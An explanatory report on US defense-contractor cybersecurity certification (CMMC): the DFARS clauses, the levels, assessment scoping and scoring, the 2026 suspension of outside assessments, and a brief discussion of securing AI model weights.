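# Cybersecurity certification of defense contractors and its recognition among allies

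## Why do governments check the computer networks of defense contractors?

Cybersecurity certification of defense contractors means checking, and attesting in writing, that companies that supply a defense ministry protect its sensitive information on their own computers. The ministry publishes a list of protections and writes it into its contracts. It then accepts the supplier's own statement that it complies, sends inspectors, or asks for a certificate from an independent assessor. The best-known program is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the US Department of Defense (DoD, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) announced in 2019. The United Kingdom opened its Defence Cyber Certification scheme in May 2025, and other allies have their own schemes.

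These programs exist because of how countries buy weapons. A navy that orders a submarine signs a contract with one large company, the prime contractor, which buys pumps, valves and software from subcontractors, which have their own suppliers. Drawings and specifications pass down the same chain, and each firm keeps its share on its own contractor network, meaning its file server, office laptops, email and perhaps rented cloud storage. The defense ministry does not own or monitor these machines, even when the files describe a weapon that took decades to develop.

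### Sensitive but unclassified

Most of this material is not classified. US law terms it controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Department of War follows the federal regulation in defining CUI as information that the government, or a company acting for it, creates or holds and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows to be handled protectively. A typical example is a dimensioned drawing of a missile fin. A lower category, federal contract information, covers the ordinary non-public paperwork of a contract and requires only fifteen basic safeguards.

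The single label is fairly recent. Federal agencies used more than 100 different markings for such information before a presidential order of November 2010, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the present program. Sekiteri (2025), in *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*, lists "for official use only" and "sensitive but unclassified" among them. The department says this mix of markings left some information poorly protected and kept other information from people who could have used it.

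"Unclassified" means only that no official has put an item under the secrecy rules, so a foreign engineer may still find it very useful.

### How small thefts add up

In June 2018 the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had broken into the network of a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, a research branch of the US Navy. According to Fortune's summary, *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018), they took 614 gigabytes, including submarine communications data and material on Sea Dragon, a secretive undersea weapons project, and the Post's report attributed the theft to China's Ministry of State Security. The Post's article, as carried by the Concord Monitor, also lists signals and sensor data and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit. All of the material was on the contractor's unclassified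 network, but the officials who described the theft said that it, "when aggregated, would be considered classified".

One sensor reading gives an adversary very little, but several thousand readings, combined with drawings of the sensor's housing and a test schedule, may be enough to work out how far away a submarine can detect another vessel. An attacker who steals from the maker of the housing one year and the testing laboratory the next has a combination of information that neither firm ever had, and neither can judge the size of the loss from its own incident. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), an interim rule that introduced the first version of CMMC, describes an "aggregate loss" of unclassified information that can erode US technical advantages.

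That loss is hard to quantify. The 2020 rule cites an estimate from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. But the estimate covers every industry, and the rule's ten-year figure ($570 billion to $1.09 trillion) is the one-year range multiplied by ten. The case for checking contractors rests more on incidents like Sea Dragon. That theft shows how much one unclassified network can hold, but Fortune's account does not describe the contractor's protections, so it is unclear whether an inspection beforehand would have kept the attackers out.

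Contractors can also have less reason to protect a government's secrets than their own. A valve maker that loses the Navy's drawings may suffer little, particularly if it never notices, while the consequences fall on the Navy's crews. Such a firm will tend to spend less on security than the Navy would like. This gives a ministry an economic reason to write protections into the contract and then check whether the firm has them.

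### From a requirement to a certificate

A security requirement does not ensure that contractors comply. The main one in US defense contracts is clause 252.204-7012 of the DFARS, the DoD's supplement to federal purchasing rules. It obliges contractors to give protected information "adequate security", which the DFARS subpart *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* defines as protection in proportion to the likelihood and consequences of a loss. At a minimum, contractors must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The deadline was the end of 2017.

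The clause gave the DoD no way to verify any of this, as the department acknowledged in its 2020 rule. In 2019 the DoD's inspector general audited a number of contractors and found that they did not apply the required controls consistently. Sekiteri's summary of the audit mentions weak passwords, unrepaired vulnerabilities and poor protection of data on removable media. The auditors also found that DoD contracting offices did not always know which of their contracts involved CUI, so the department could hardly have listed all the networks that needed checking, let alone checked them.

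An imaginary machine shop illustrates the differences between the ways of checking. It has forty employees, makes valve bodies for a submarine builder, and keeps the drawings on an office server. One of the 110 requirements is multifactor authentication, which requires a person logging in to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password.

In a self-assessment, someone at the shop decides which requirements it meets and enters the resulting score, at most 110, in a DoD database. A senior company official then affirms that the score is correct. The DoD receives only the score and the affirmation. An honest assessor may still make mistakes, such as concluding that multifactor authentication is in place because everybody in the office types in a code, while forgetting the terminal beside the milling machine where the night shift shares one password.

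The Department of Defense (DoD) inspects contractors through its own Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). Contractors must give the center's inspectors access to premises, systems and staff, so an inspector can, for example, ask someone to log in to a milling machine. The center usually schedules a visit three to six months ahead, which gives the contractor time to fix problems such as shared passwords. It has few inspectors for the size of the job, so a forty-person shop would probably never be inspected. By October 2024 the center had assessed 357 entities, including the major prime contractors, while the DoD expected some 8,350 medium and large firms alone to need an independent check.

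The DoD addresses that shortage with certificates from outside assessors. The shop hires a CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization (C3PAO), an accredited private firm, to test the same 110 requirements that the shop would otherwise have tested itself. If the shop passes, its certificate lasts three years, provided that a senior official affirms every year that the protections are still in place. The shop chooses and pays its assessor, which creates the same potential conflict of interest as when a company chooses and pays its financial auditor.

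The certificate is also useful to the submarine builder. The Department of Defense has no tool that lets a prime contractor look up its suppliers' results, according to its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), the contract rule in force since 10 November 2025. However, a supplier may choose to show its certificate to a customer.

In its 2024 rule, the DoD estimated that a self-assessment would cost a small firm $34,277 and an outside assessment $101,752. The assessor's fee makes up $31,234 of the larger figure. Most of the rest pays for the firm's managers and consultants to prepare the evidence and attend the assessment. Neither figure includes the protections themselves, because the DoD assumed that contractors had already installed them to meet the 2017 deadline. That assumption looks generous after the 2019 audit, and a firm that still has to buy equipment will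 pay more.

A certificate covers a particular network, or sometimes only a segment of one, rather than the whole company. The shop could move its drawings onto a few isolated computers and have the assessor examine just those. Or it could read the drawings solely on the submarine builder's system and need no assessment, because the 2025 rule exempts subcontractors that keep no protected information on their own systems. An assessment also shows only how the network stood on the days when the assessor looked. For the two or three years afterwards, the DoD again relies on the shop's annual statement that it still complies.

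The DoD does not currently require outside certificates as a general condition of its contracts. It had planned to start doing so on 10 November 2026, in the second phase of the program, but suspended that phase on 13 July, as it announced in the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). For now it relies on contractors' self-assessments and selected inspections by its own staff.

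### Classified work

Classified contracts come under a separate, older system, which in the United States is the National Industrial Security Program. It developed around paper documents and locked rooms, and it clears people and buildings. Investigators check employees' backgrounds before those employees may see secrets, and officials examine a company's premises and ownership, especially any foreign owners. The DFARS rules for unclassified networks did not change this program, so a machine shop might hold a clearance for its building and still fail the multifactor authentication requirement for its office network. Allies often accept each other's clearances. Under bilateral security agreements, one government asks the other to confirm that a firm or an engineer holds a clearance and relies on the answer instead of running its own investigation.

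### Recognition between countries

Recognition of a cybersecurity certificate would work in a similar way, with one country accepting another's certificate in place of its own check. Suppose the machine shop were in Sheffield, had a British certificate, and bid for the same American valve bodies. With recognition, the DoD would accept the British certificate as sufficient. Without it, the shop would have to satisfy the American rules separately for the same server, quite possibly with much the same evidence in a different form. Passing the American assessment would not count as recognition, because the shop would still have gone through two checks.

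Alex Major, a lawyer who advises contractors on CMMC, told Reuters reporters Lampert and Stone that the program is especially hard on international suppliers, who must also comply with European privacy law and other regional cyber standards. If allies recognized each other's certifications, these suppliers would be spared a second assessment, but that would not necessarily help when two countries give conflicting instructions about how to store or label the same file.

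### Exfiltration and model weights

In 2018, the Navy's contractor suffered an exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of data out of a network. A victim of exfiltration still has every file, and its machines may keep working normally, so it can take a long time to notice, if it notices at all.

An intruder can steal an AI model's weights in the same way as the valve drawings, since both are files on a network. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and whoever copies them can run it without paying for the training. A thief who wants to reproduce a submarine has to gather thousands of pieces from many firms, but a complete set of weights is the finished product, so one successful theft may be enough.

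People now ask whether defense certification could serve AI developers largely because Congress has pointed the DoD in that direction. Section 1513 of the defense policy law enacted in December 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) orders a security framework for the AI systems the DoD acquires, including their weights. It directs the department to build the framework onto existing programs such as CMMC as far as feasible, but sets no deadline, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) notes. There is also pressure from outside defense purchasing. An Illinois law described in Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* will require large developers to protect their weights from theft starting 1 January 2027, and *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues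 that Washington should stop leaving the security of the leading AI companies to the companies themselves.

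## What do the US rules require, and how is a contractor scored?

A company that keeps the DoD's unclassified data must protect it and prove that it does. The duty to protect came first, under DFARS clause 252.204-7012, which contractors call 7012. The clause took roughly its present form in October 2016, when an amendment (Federal Register, 2016) clarified that it covers every category of CUI and applies only to unclassified systems that a contractor owns or that someone runs on its behalf. Contracts purely for off-the-shelf goods were exempt.

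The DoD took longer to require proof of compliance. It announced CMMC in 2019 and wrote a first version into the DFARS in 2020. That version had five levels, and the third added 20 DoD practices to the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. In November 2021 the DoD simplified the program by cutting the levels to three, dropping the practices it had added and letting many firms go back to assessing themselves. The 2020 text remained in the DFARS, however, and a requirement from it was due to take effect on 1 October 2025, so in September the DoD had to order its contracting officers not to use the old clause (Friedman, 2025, *DOD issues class deviation to postpone CMMC requirement from 2020*).

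Two regulations govern the current program. The DoD published the program rule on 15 October 2024 as part 170 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR part 170). It defines the levels, assessments and scores. The contract rule of 10 September 2025 makes them contract conditions.

The Department of Defense planned to introduce the requirements in four phases, each starting a year after the one before:

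- **Phase 1, from 10 November 2025.** Bidders need a self-assessment at Level 1 or Level 2. The DoD may ask for an outside assessment instead.
- **Phase 2, from 10 November 2026.** Outside assessments become the normal condition of award where a contract calls for them. The DoD suspended this step in July 2026.
- **Phase 3, from 10 November 2027.** The DoD also demands an outside assessment before it extends a contract awarded under the new rules, and it brings in Level 3.
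- **Phase 4, from 10 November 2028.** The requirements reach all applicable contracts, including extensions of those that predate the program.

Program offices have a good deal of discretion until the last phase begins on 10 November 2028. Until then, under the DFARS's *Solicitation provision and contract clause* (2025), contracting officers insert the CMMC clause only if the program office has decided that the contractor needs a particular CMMC level.

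### Clause 7012: protect and report

Clause 7012 contains the substantive duties, the first of which is to apply SP 800-171. As originally worded, the clause requires whichever revision is in effect when the DoD invites bids. The DoD changed this with a class deviation, an order that tells contracting officers to use different text from the published regulation. The notice in ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* sets the requirement at Revision 2, so contractors do not have to follow NIST's later Revision 3.

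A contractor may ask to depart from the standard by writing to the contracting officer. The DoD's chief information officer then decides whether a requirement does not apply or whether another measure would work equally well.

Under the rest of the clause, a contractor that discovers a cyber incident on a covered system must look for signs that protected information has leaked and identify the computers, data and user accounts involved. It must also report the incident to the DoD within 72 hours of discovering it. The reporting website requires a DoD-approved digital certificate, so a firm that applies for one only after an attack will use up some of its 72 hours.

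Under *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, the contractor must then do the following:

- send any malicious software that it isolates to the DoD Cyber Crime Center, and not to the contracting officer;
- keep copies of the affected systems, and its records of network traffic, for at least 90 days, so that the DoD can ask for them;
- give the DoD access to further information or equipment if the DoD wants to conduct a forensic analysis.

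The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) bars DoD officials from treating a cyber incident report, by itself, as evidence that the contractor failed to provide adequate security. Officials must consider the report as part of an overall assessment of the firm. Otherwise, firms might not report incidents because doing so could look like an admission of bad security.

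The contractor must also copy the clause, unaltered, into any subcontract that involves protected information. The submarine builder would put clause 7012 into its order to the forty-person machine shop for valve bodies, and the shop would put it into its order to a coating firm if that firm needs the drawings. A subcontractor that has an incident reports it directly to the DoD and gives the DoD's reference number to its customer. The clause does not require it to tell the customer what the intruders took.

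### Clauses 7019 and 7020: report a score

In 2020 the DoD added two provisions to see how well contractors were complying. Provision 7019 notified bidders that a firm subject to SP 800-171 needed an assessment to be considered for award, according to the DFARS's *Notice of NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2023). Under the draft text in the DFARS's *Assessing Contractor Implementation of Cybersecurity Requirements*, the assessment could be no more than three years old. A "Basic" assessment, or self-assessment, was enough.

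Clause 7020 gave government inspectors their right of access and governed the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), the database that holds the scores. The version that the Defense Acquisition Regulations System (2021) codified called for each score and the date on which the firm expected to reach 110. Neither provision set a minimum score, so a firm could report one far below 110, name a date for reaching 110, and remain eligible for the contract.

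The DoD has since deleted 7019 and replaced 7020 with clause 252.240-7997. *Why the RFO Ended DFARS 7019 and 7020*, by the security vendor Summit 7, dates the change to 1 February 2026. *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, a law-firm analysis in JD Supra, explains that in practice self-assessments now come solely under CMMC.

The replacement clause covers only the two kinds of assessment that the government carries out itself. In a Medium assessment, government staff review the contractor's documents and discuss them with its staff. In a High assessment, they also have the contractor demonstrate that its protections work as its security plan describes. The contractor then has 14 business days to contest the findings. If the DoD's result differs from a self-assessment or an outside assessor's certificate, the DoD's result prevails.

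### Clause 7021: hold a status

DFARS clause 7021, *Contractor Compliance With the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Level Requirements* (2025), requires a contractor to hold a current CMMC status at or above the level the contracting officer writes into the contract, for as long as the contract lasts. The contractor may put contract data only on systems that have that status. Every year, a senior official must affirm compliance in SPRS, separately for each system.

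A Level 2 status is current only if it is no more than three years old, the latest affirmation is no more than a year old, and the contractor's compliance has not changed in the meantime. A firm that switches off a required protection eight months after its assessment therefore no longer has a current status, even though the database still shows a valid entry.

Before it awards a subcontract, the contractor has to make sure that the subcontractor holds a status suited to the data it will receive. The program rule sets the minimum:

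- A subcontractor that handles only federal contract information needs Level 1.
- One that handles CUI needs at least a Level 2 self-assessment.
- If the main contract calls for an outside assessment at Level 2, so does a subcontract involving CUI.
- If the main contract calls for Level 3, the subcontractor still needs only an outside assessment at Level 2, unless the DoD gives specific instructions.

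The DoD reserves Level 3 for its most critical programs, but a supplier to such a program may hold some of the same drawings under the lighter Level 2 rules. A supplier usually holds less material than the prime contractor, which is a reason to require less of suppliers. But the Sea Dragon theft was damaging because one supplier held a large amount of material.

Clause 7021 does not change contractors' protective duties. In very limited circumstances, the rule lets a senior DoD official waive CMMC for a particular purchase, but the contractor must still follow clause 7012.

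### The three levels

| Level | Data that triggers it | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The contractor | Every year |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI | 110 | The contractor | Every three years |
| 2, certified | CUI, where the DoD wants an independent check | The same 110 | An outside assessor | Every three years |
| 3 | CUI in the most critical programs | The same 110, plus 24 | An outside assessor for the 110, DIBCAC for the 24 | Every three years for each |

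Every status also requires the yearly affirmation. The DoD's program managers choose the level for each purchase. Under the program rule, they are to consider how critical the military capability is, what kind of technology the contract involves, how likely the data is to be lost, and how much harm the loss would cause.

Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, such as controlling who can log in, keeping antivirus software up to date and wiping old disks before disposal. A firm must meet all 15.

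Level 2 has the same requirements as SP 800-171. They fall into 14 families, including access control, staff training, incident response and physical security, according to slides from the office of the Department of Defense's chief information officer (DoD CIO).

Level 3 is for contractors that the DoD expects state-backed attackers to pursue. The program rule describes such an adversary as having sophisticated expertise and large resources, persisting over a long period, and adapting to its target's defenses. The DoD picked the 24 extra requirements from SP 800-172 and filled in the values that NIST had left open. A Level 3 contractor must run a security operations center around the clock, have a response team that can deploy within 24 hours, search its network for intruders that its defenses have missed, and test those defenses by simulated attack at least once a year. DIBCAC will not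 begin a Level 3 assessment until an outside assessor has certified the same systems at Level 2 with every requirement met.

### Drawing the boundary

The contractor begins an assessment by deciding what the assessor will examine. The assessment covers any device that processes, stores or transmits CUI, and any device that protects one of those devices. The program rule sorts a contractor's equipment into five categories, and the machine shop could easily own something in each.

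Its file server and the computers staff use to open the drawings are CUI assets. An assessor checks them against all 110 requirements. The firewall is a security protection asset, and the assessor checks it against the requirements relevant to its function.

The bookkeeper's laptop is on the same network. Company policy forbids putting drawings on it, but no technical control prevents it. The rule classes this laptop as a "contractor risk managed asset". The assessor reads how the shop's documents describe it and, if the description is good enough, does not check it further. If something looks doubtful, the assessor may make a limited check, which must not materially increase the assessment's length or cost.

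The computer built into the milling machine is a specialized asset, a category for equipment that can hold CUI but cannot be fully secured. At Level 2, the assessor only reviews the paperwork on it. At Level 3, DIBCAC checks it against all 24 extra requirements, which the shop may meet by using an intermediary device, such as a filter between the machine and the network.

Everything physically or logically separate from the CUI falls outside the boundary. A tablet used only to control a remote desktop also falls outside if the contractor has configured it so that only the screen image, keystrokes and mouse movements pass through it.

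These categories keep the cost down, and a smaller boundary can improve security by leaving fewer places where drawings might be stored. But the bookkeeper's laptop is the weak point, because an intruder who takes it over through a malicious email attachment is on the same network as the drawings, and the assessor may have only read a paragraph about the laptop.

### Cloud providers and other outside help

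If a contractor stores CUI with a cloud provider, clause 7012 and the program rule require the service either to be authorized at the Moderate level or higher under FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services for government use, or to show that it meets equivalent requirements under DoD policy. Clause 7012 also requires the contractor to make sure that the provider will comply with its rules on reporting incidents, preserving evidence and giving investigators access.

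An employee at the shop can trigger this rule by accident, for example by emailing a valve drawing through an ordinary commercial mail service. That service has then transmitted CUI and needs to meet the Moderate baseline.

An outside company that is not a cloud provider needs no FedRAMP authorization. If a local technician's firm manages the shop's server and can open the files on it, for example, the assessor examines the firm's services as part of the shop's own assessment. A cloud service that holds only security data, such as firewall logs, also needs no FedRAMP authorization, and the assessor examines it as a security protection asset.

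When a contractor rents a compliant cloud service, its own equipment that connects to the service remains inside the boundary. A written matrix must set out which requirements the provider handles and which the contractor handles. At Level 3, the contractor must also produce evidence for any of the 24 extra requirements that it relies on the provider to meet.

### The assessment itself

Next the assessor examines the system security plan, which describes the boundary, the protections in place and the connections to other systems. A contractor without an up-to-date plan receives no score, because the assessor records that the assessment could not be completed.

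The assessor then works through the 110 requirements, which NIST's companion guide, SP 800-171A, breaks into 320 assessment objectives. Each objective is a statement about the network that is either true or false, and if any objective is false, the firm has not met that requirement. The requirement for multifactor authentication, for example, has four objectives. The firm must have identified its privileged (administrator) accounts, and it must use multifactor authentication when those accounts log in at the machine itself, when they log in over the network, and when ordinary accounts log in over the network.

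SP 800-171A gives assessors three methods for checking whether a contractor meets a requirement. They can examine things such as policies, settings and logs. They can interview staff, which often reveals that they have never heard of a policy. They can also run tests, for instance by watching an employee log in, which would reveal the machine shop's shared password.

Assessors accept documents as evidence only in final form, so a draft policy does not count. They mark each requirement "met", "not met" or "not applicable", and "not applicable" earns the same credit as "met".

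A contractor that fails a requirement has until ten business days after the active part of the assessment to show additional evidence that it meets the requirement. This is allowed only if the assessor has not yet delivered the final report and the new evidence does not undermine other findings.

After an outside assessment, the assessor enters the results into a DoD system that forwards them to SPRS. The contractor must keep its evidence for six years. It also gives the assessor a short code computed from each file, which would no longer match if anyone later altered the file, and the assessor uploads the list of codes. Finally, the senior official affirms that the firm complies and will continue to comply.

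### The arithmetic

A Level 2 score starts at 110 and falls with each unmet requirement. The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the codified text of section 170.24, sets three prices:

- **Five points** for a requirement whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of the network or to exfiltration of CUI. There are 42 of these, including scanning for vulnerabilities, monitoring network traffic and training staff to recognize risks.
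- **Three points** for one whose absence has a specific and confined effect. There are 14.
- **One point** for one whose absence has a limited or indirect effect. There are 51.

For two requirements, the number of points lost depends on how much the firm has done. A firm with no multifactor authentication loses five points, and one that has it only for remote and privileged users loses three. A firm that does not encrypt CUI loses five points, and one that encrypts it with software that has not passed the federal validation program for cryptography loses three. The remaining requirement, the system security plan, has no point value because a firm without one cannot be scored.

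A firm that met no requirement except the plan would lose (42 × 5) + (14 × 3) + (51 × 1) + (2 × 5) = 313 points. Its score would be 110 − 313 = −203, the lowest possible.

A single bad habit can lead to several deductions. The shop would probably lose three points because its night-shift terminal does not require a second proof of identity. Because several people share one account there, an assessor could also deduct five points for failing to identify users and three for being unable to trace actions to individuals. A shop with no other faults would then score 99.

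A firm with full marks receives "final" status. A firm that falls short may still qualify for "conditional" status, which is enough to win a contract, if it passes every test in section 170.21. It must score at least 88 out of 110, or 80%. Each unmet requirement must be worth only one point, with an exception for encryption that works but lacks federal validation. The firm must also meet six named requirements: a security plan, control of connections to external systems, control of what it posts publicly, visitor escorts, entry logs, and management of keys or other access devices.

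| What the contractor has not met | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 one-point requirements, none of them on the barred list | 110 − 22 = 88 | Conditional status |
| 23 one-point requirements | 110 − 23 = 87 | No status |
| Validated encryption, and 19 one-point requirements off the barred list | 110 − 3 − 19 = 88 | Conditional status |
| One five-point requirement | 110 − 5 = 105 | No status |
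| Only the requirement to escort visitors | 110 − 1 = 109 | No status |

Conditional status lasts at most 180 days. Within that time, the contractor must fix everything on its plan of action and milestones, the list of items it failed, and pass a closeout assessment covering only those items. If it misses the deadline, the status expires, it cannot win further contracts that require that status for the system, and the DoD can use its ordinary contractual remedies. If it passes, the three years still run from the date of the conditional status.

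Level 3 scoring is simpler. Each of the 24 requirements is worth one point, and conditional status again requires at least 80 percent, so a contractor must meet at least 20. Seven requirements, including those for a security operations center and a response team, must be met before a contractor can receive conditional status.

### What a score means

A firm that scores 88 can win a contract that a firm scoring 105 cannot, so the score alone does not rank contractors by eligibility, and the DoD did not design it to. The rule reflects a judgment that certain single failures are worse than many small ones. An attacker needs only one way in, so a firm that never scans for vulnerabilities may be in more danger than one with twenty-two gaps in its record-keeping.

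The one-point requirements make the judgment harder to defend. They include limiting failed login attempts, enforcing password complexity, protecting backups, rehearsing incident response and protecting the confidentiality of stored CUI. A firm that lacks all five loses as many points as one that fails to train its staff in security awareness. A firm could lack these five, along with seventeen others, and hold conditional status for six months. An intruder in that firm's network could find the drawings unprotected on the server and in the backups.

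Adding up the deductions also treats weaknesses as independent, though attackers often combine them. Weak passwords matter much more if the system allows unlimited guesses, yet each gap deducts one point whether the firm has one or both. The regulation bases the weights on the expected effect of not meeting a requirement and on NIST's division of the requirements into basic and derived ones. It includes no data on how intruders have broken into systems.

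A contractor can score a perfect 110 without having every protection in place. The assessor must mark a requirement as met if the contractor has documented an "enduring exception", such as test equipment that nobody can bring up to standard, along with any measures that reduce the risk. The same applies to a "temporary deficiency" that the contractor is working to correct. The program rule's example is encryption software that needs a security patch, where the patched version has not yet been through federal validation. Installing the patch is the safer choice, so it makes sense that contractors lose no points for it. But the rule sets no standard limit on how long a temporary deficiency may last.

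Scores and certificates apply to individual systems rather than to whole companies, so a contractor with several networks may hold a different status for each. SPRS gives each assessment its own ten-character identifier.

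## Why did the Pentagon suspend outside audits in 2026?

The DoD suspended outside assessments on 13 July 2026, four months before the second phase of CMMC would have made them a normal condition of award for many contracts involving CUI. It argued that the assessments cost small suppliers too much and that there were too few assessors. Defenders of the program answered that most of the expense comes from meeting the security standard, which the suspension left in force.

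### From suspension to binding order

Kirsten Davies, the DoD's chief information officer, halted Phase 2 in a memorandum that also created a CMMC Reform Task Force and gave it 60 days to review the entire program. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) reports that she called CMMC in its current form "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly. A second memorandum, from Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, gave contracting officers their instructions.

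*DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes those instructions. Officers had to delete any demand for an outside assessment or for Level 3 from open invitations to bid "as soon as possible". In existing contracts they could wait until the next option period or routine modification, and the old terms applied until then. The DoD would grant no waivers during the review. According to Latham & Watkins' *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD Suspension of CMMC Phase 2*, few would be needed, because program offices could no longer ask for the assessments that a waiver would excuse.

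The DoD also suspended Level 3, which covers the most critical programs. Cost to small firms does not obviously explain that decision, but Level 3 requires an outside certificate at Level 2, so the DoD could hardly keep Level 3 after suspending outside certification at Level 2.

When Davies briefed reporters, her office had not yet informed the Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits the outside assessors, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. She and Duffey did not rule out cancelling CMMC.

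The task force first met on 16 July. It included officials from the DoD's acquisition, intelligence and legal offices, the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the White House, but Davies declined to name its members. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* reports that she planned 60 days of review, about 15 more to compile the recommendations, and a public report shortly afterward.

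The DoD also published a request for information, with replies due on 14 August. In questions reproduced by the SBA Office of Advocacy, the department asked firms which costs were most prohibitive, which security controls reduced risk and which merely added overhead. It also asked whether self-assessments had changed how firms approached security or were "performed only for compliance purposes".

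Davies told a conference on 9 September that more than 1,100 responses had arrived, totaling over 10,000 pages. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes her as saying that more than half of the respondents favored pausing the program and seeking "some level of reform". That result is hard to interpret because firms that wanted cheaper audits and firms that wanted none could both have favored this.

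By then the DoD had given the suspension a firmer legal basis. On 3 September John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy, issued a class deviation ordering contracting officers to remove all outside-assessment requirements from contracts. Officers now follow the text of the government's wider overhaul of its purchasing rules instead of the November 2025 contract rule. Reversing a deviation is more complicated than lifting a suspension, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation*. However, a deviation cannot amend the separate program rule in 32 CFR part 170, so the three levels and the scoring method remain in place.

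### What contractors must still do

The Department of War now describes CMMC as paused in Phase 1, in which the department may require only self-assessments, at Level 1 or Level 2. In late July, Fuentes and colleagues still advised that program offices could demand an outside assessment at their discretion, but the September deviation made that advice out of date.

Contractors' other duties still apply, including the 110 requirements, the yearly affirmation and incident reports within 72 hours, and the DoD can still send its own inspectors. In the meantime, the DoD is using "Brilliant at the Basics", its list of ten basic standards for office and factory systems, as a practical benchmark, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

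For the forty-person machine shop, the main change is that nobody from outside will test its answers unless the DoD picks it for an inspection, but its legal risk may have grown. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a firm that knowingly makes a false affirmation, and an employee who reports the firm can share in the money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Fuentes and colleagues argue that an outside certificate would have given the shop a documented record to defend itself with. Their law firm sells advice on such claims, but the universities' technology association EDUCAUSE raised the same concern. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) describes the association's request for a "safe harbor" that would protect organizations making documented good-faith efforts to comply.

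Defense contractors may soon face similar requirements in their work for other federal agencies. In June 2026, the council that writes government-wide purchasing rules updated a proposal to apply requirements derived from SP 800-171 to CUI in all federal contracts.

### What the audit costs and what the standard costs

The most widely repeated figure in the dispute, $600,000, comes from the SBA. Its administrator, Kelly Loeffler, had toured small manufacturers and heard many complaints about CMMC. In a news release on the day of the suspension, SBA (2026) estimated that a small firm's total compliance costs could reach about $593,800 if it needed an outside assessment and $388,600 if it could assess itself.

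Some accounts then reported the total as the price of the audit. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026), for example, reports that an outside assessment can cost $600,000. The DoD's 2024 estimate, which covers only the assessment and the work around it, is far lower.

| Estimate for a small firm | With self-assessment | With outside assessment | Difference |
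|---|---|---|---|
| DoD, 2024: preparing for, undergoing and affirming the assessment | $34,277 | $101,752 | $67,475 |
| SBA, 2026: total compliance, upper figure | $388,600 | $593,800 | $205,200 |

By the SBA's figures, a firm that avoids the outside audit still pays about 65% of the full amount, and the suspension does not reduce that portion. The SBA's estimate of the cost difference between certifying with and without the audit is three times the DoD's, and its release gives no breakdown to explain why. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2026) records that the office had earlier told the DoD it was underestimating compliance costs, and that it asked firms to bring their actual costs to a meeting in March 2026. The release does not mention whether the SBA's estimate uses the costs those firms reported.

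Davies also cited SBA data showing that later phases could cost small and medium-sized firms more than $7 billion a year, or about $70,000 for each of the 100,000 firms she mentioned. The $593,800 maximum, spread over a certificate's three-year life, is almost $200,000 a year. The two figures are consistent only if most firms pay far less than the maximum, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a typical supplier would spend.

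*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, separates the costs of the assessment, of preparing evidence for it, and of fixing weaknesses that the firm should already have fixed. The last can be the largest. It may include new login tools, encryption, a separate network for CUI and staff to monitor it, followed by yearly bills for licenses and monitoring. Fuentes and colleagues put first-year spending on the standard at $148,200 for a small business and $543,400 for a larger one, compared with roughly $105,000 for an outside assessment.

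Contractors already had to meet the standard, but the audit still causes some of the spending on these repairs. A firm that had never installed multifactor authentication could put off the expense as long as nobody checked, and the prospect of an assessor forced it to pay or leave the defense business. The suspension saves a compliant firm the assessor's fee and some weeks of preparation. A non-compliant firm saves these too, and can also keep postponing the security itself, an outcome the DoD insists it does not want.

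Preparing evidence is the hardest cost to assign. SP 800-171 itself requires a security plan and other paperwork, but firms write much more because they fear failing an assessment. EDUCAUSE told the DoD that managing and documenting compliance often costs universities more than the protections do. The Cyber AB, which had to meet the standard itself, made a similar complaint in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), its reply to the request for information. Its staff rewrote policies to match assessors' keywords, and it paid for a full practice assessment before the real one. The DoD probably has the most room to cut costs on paperwork, because reducing it would not remove any protections.

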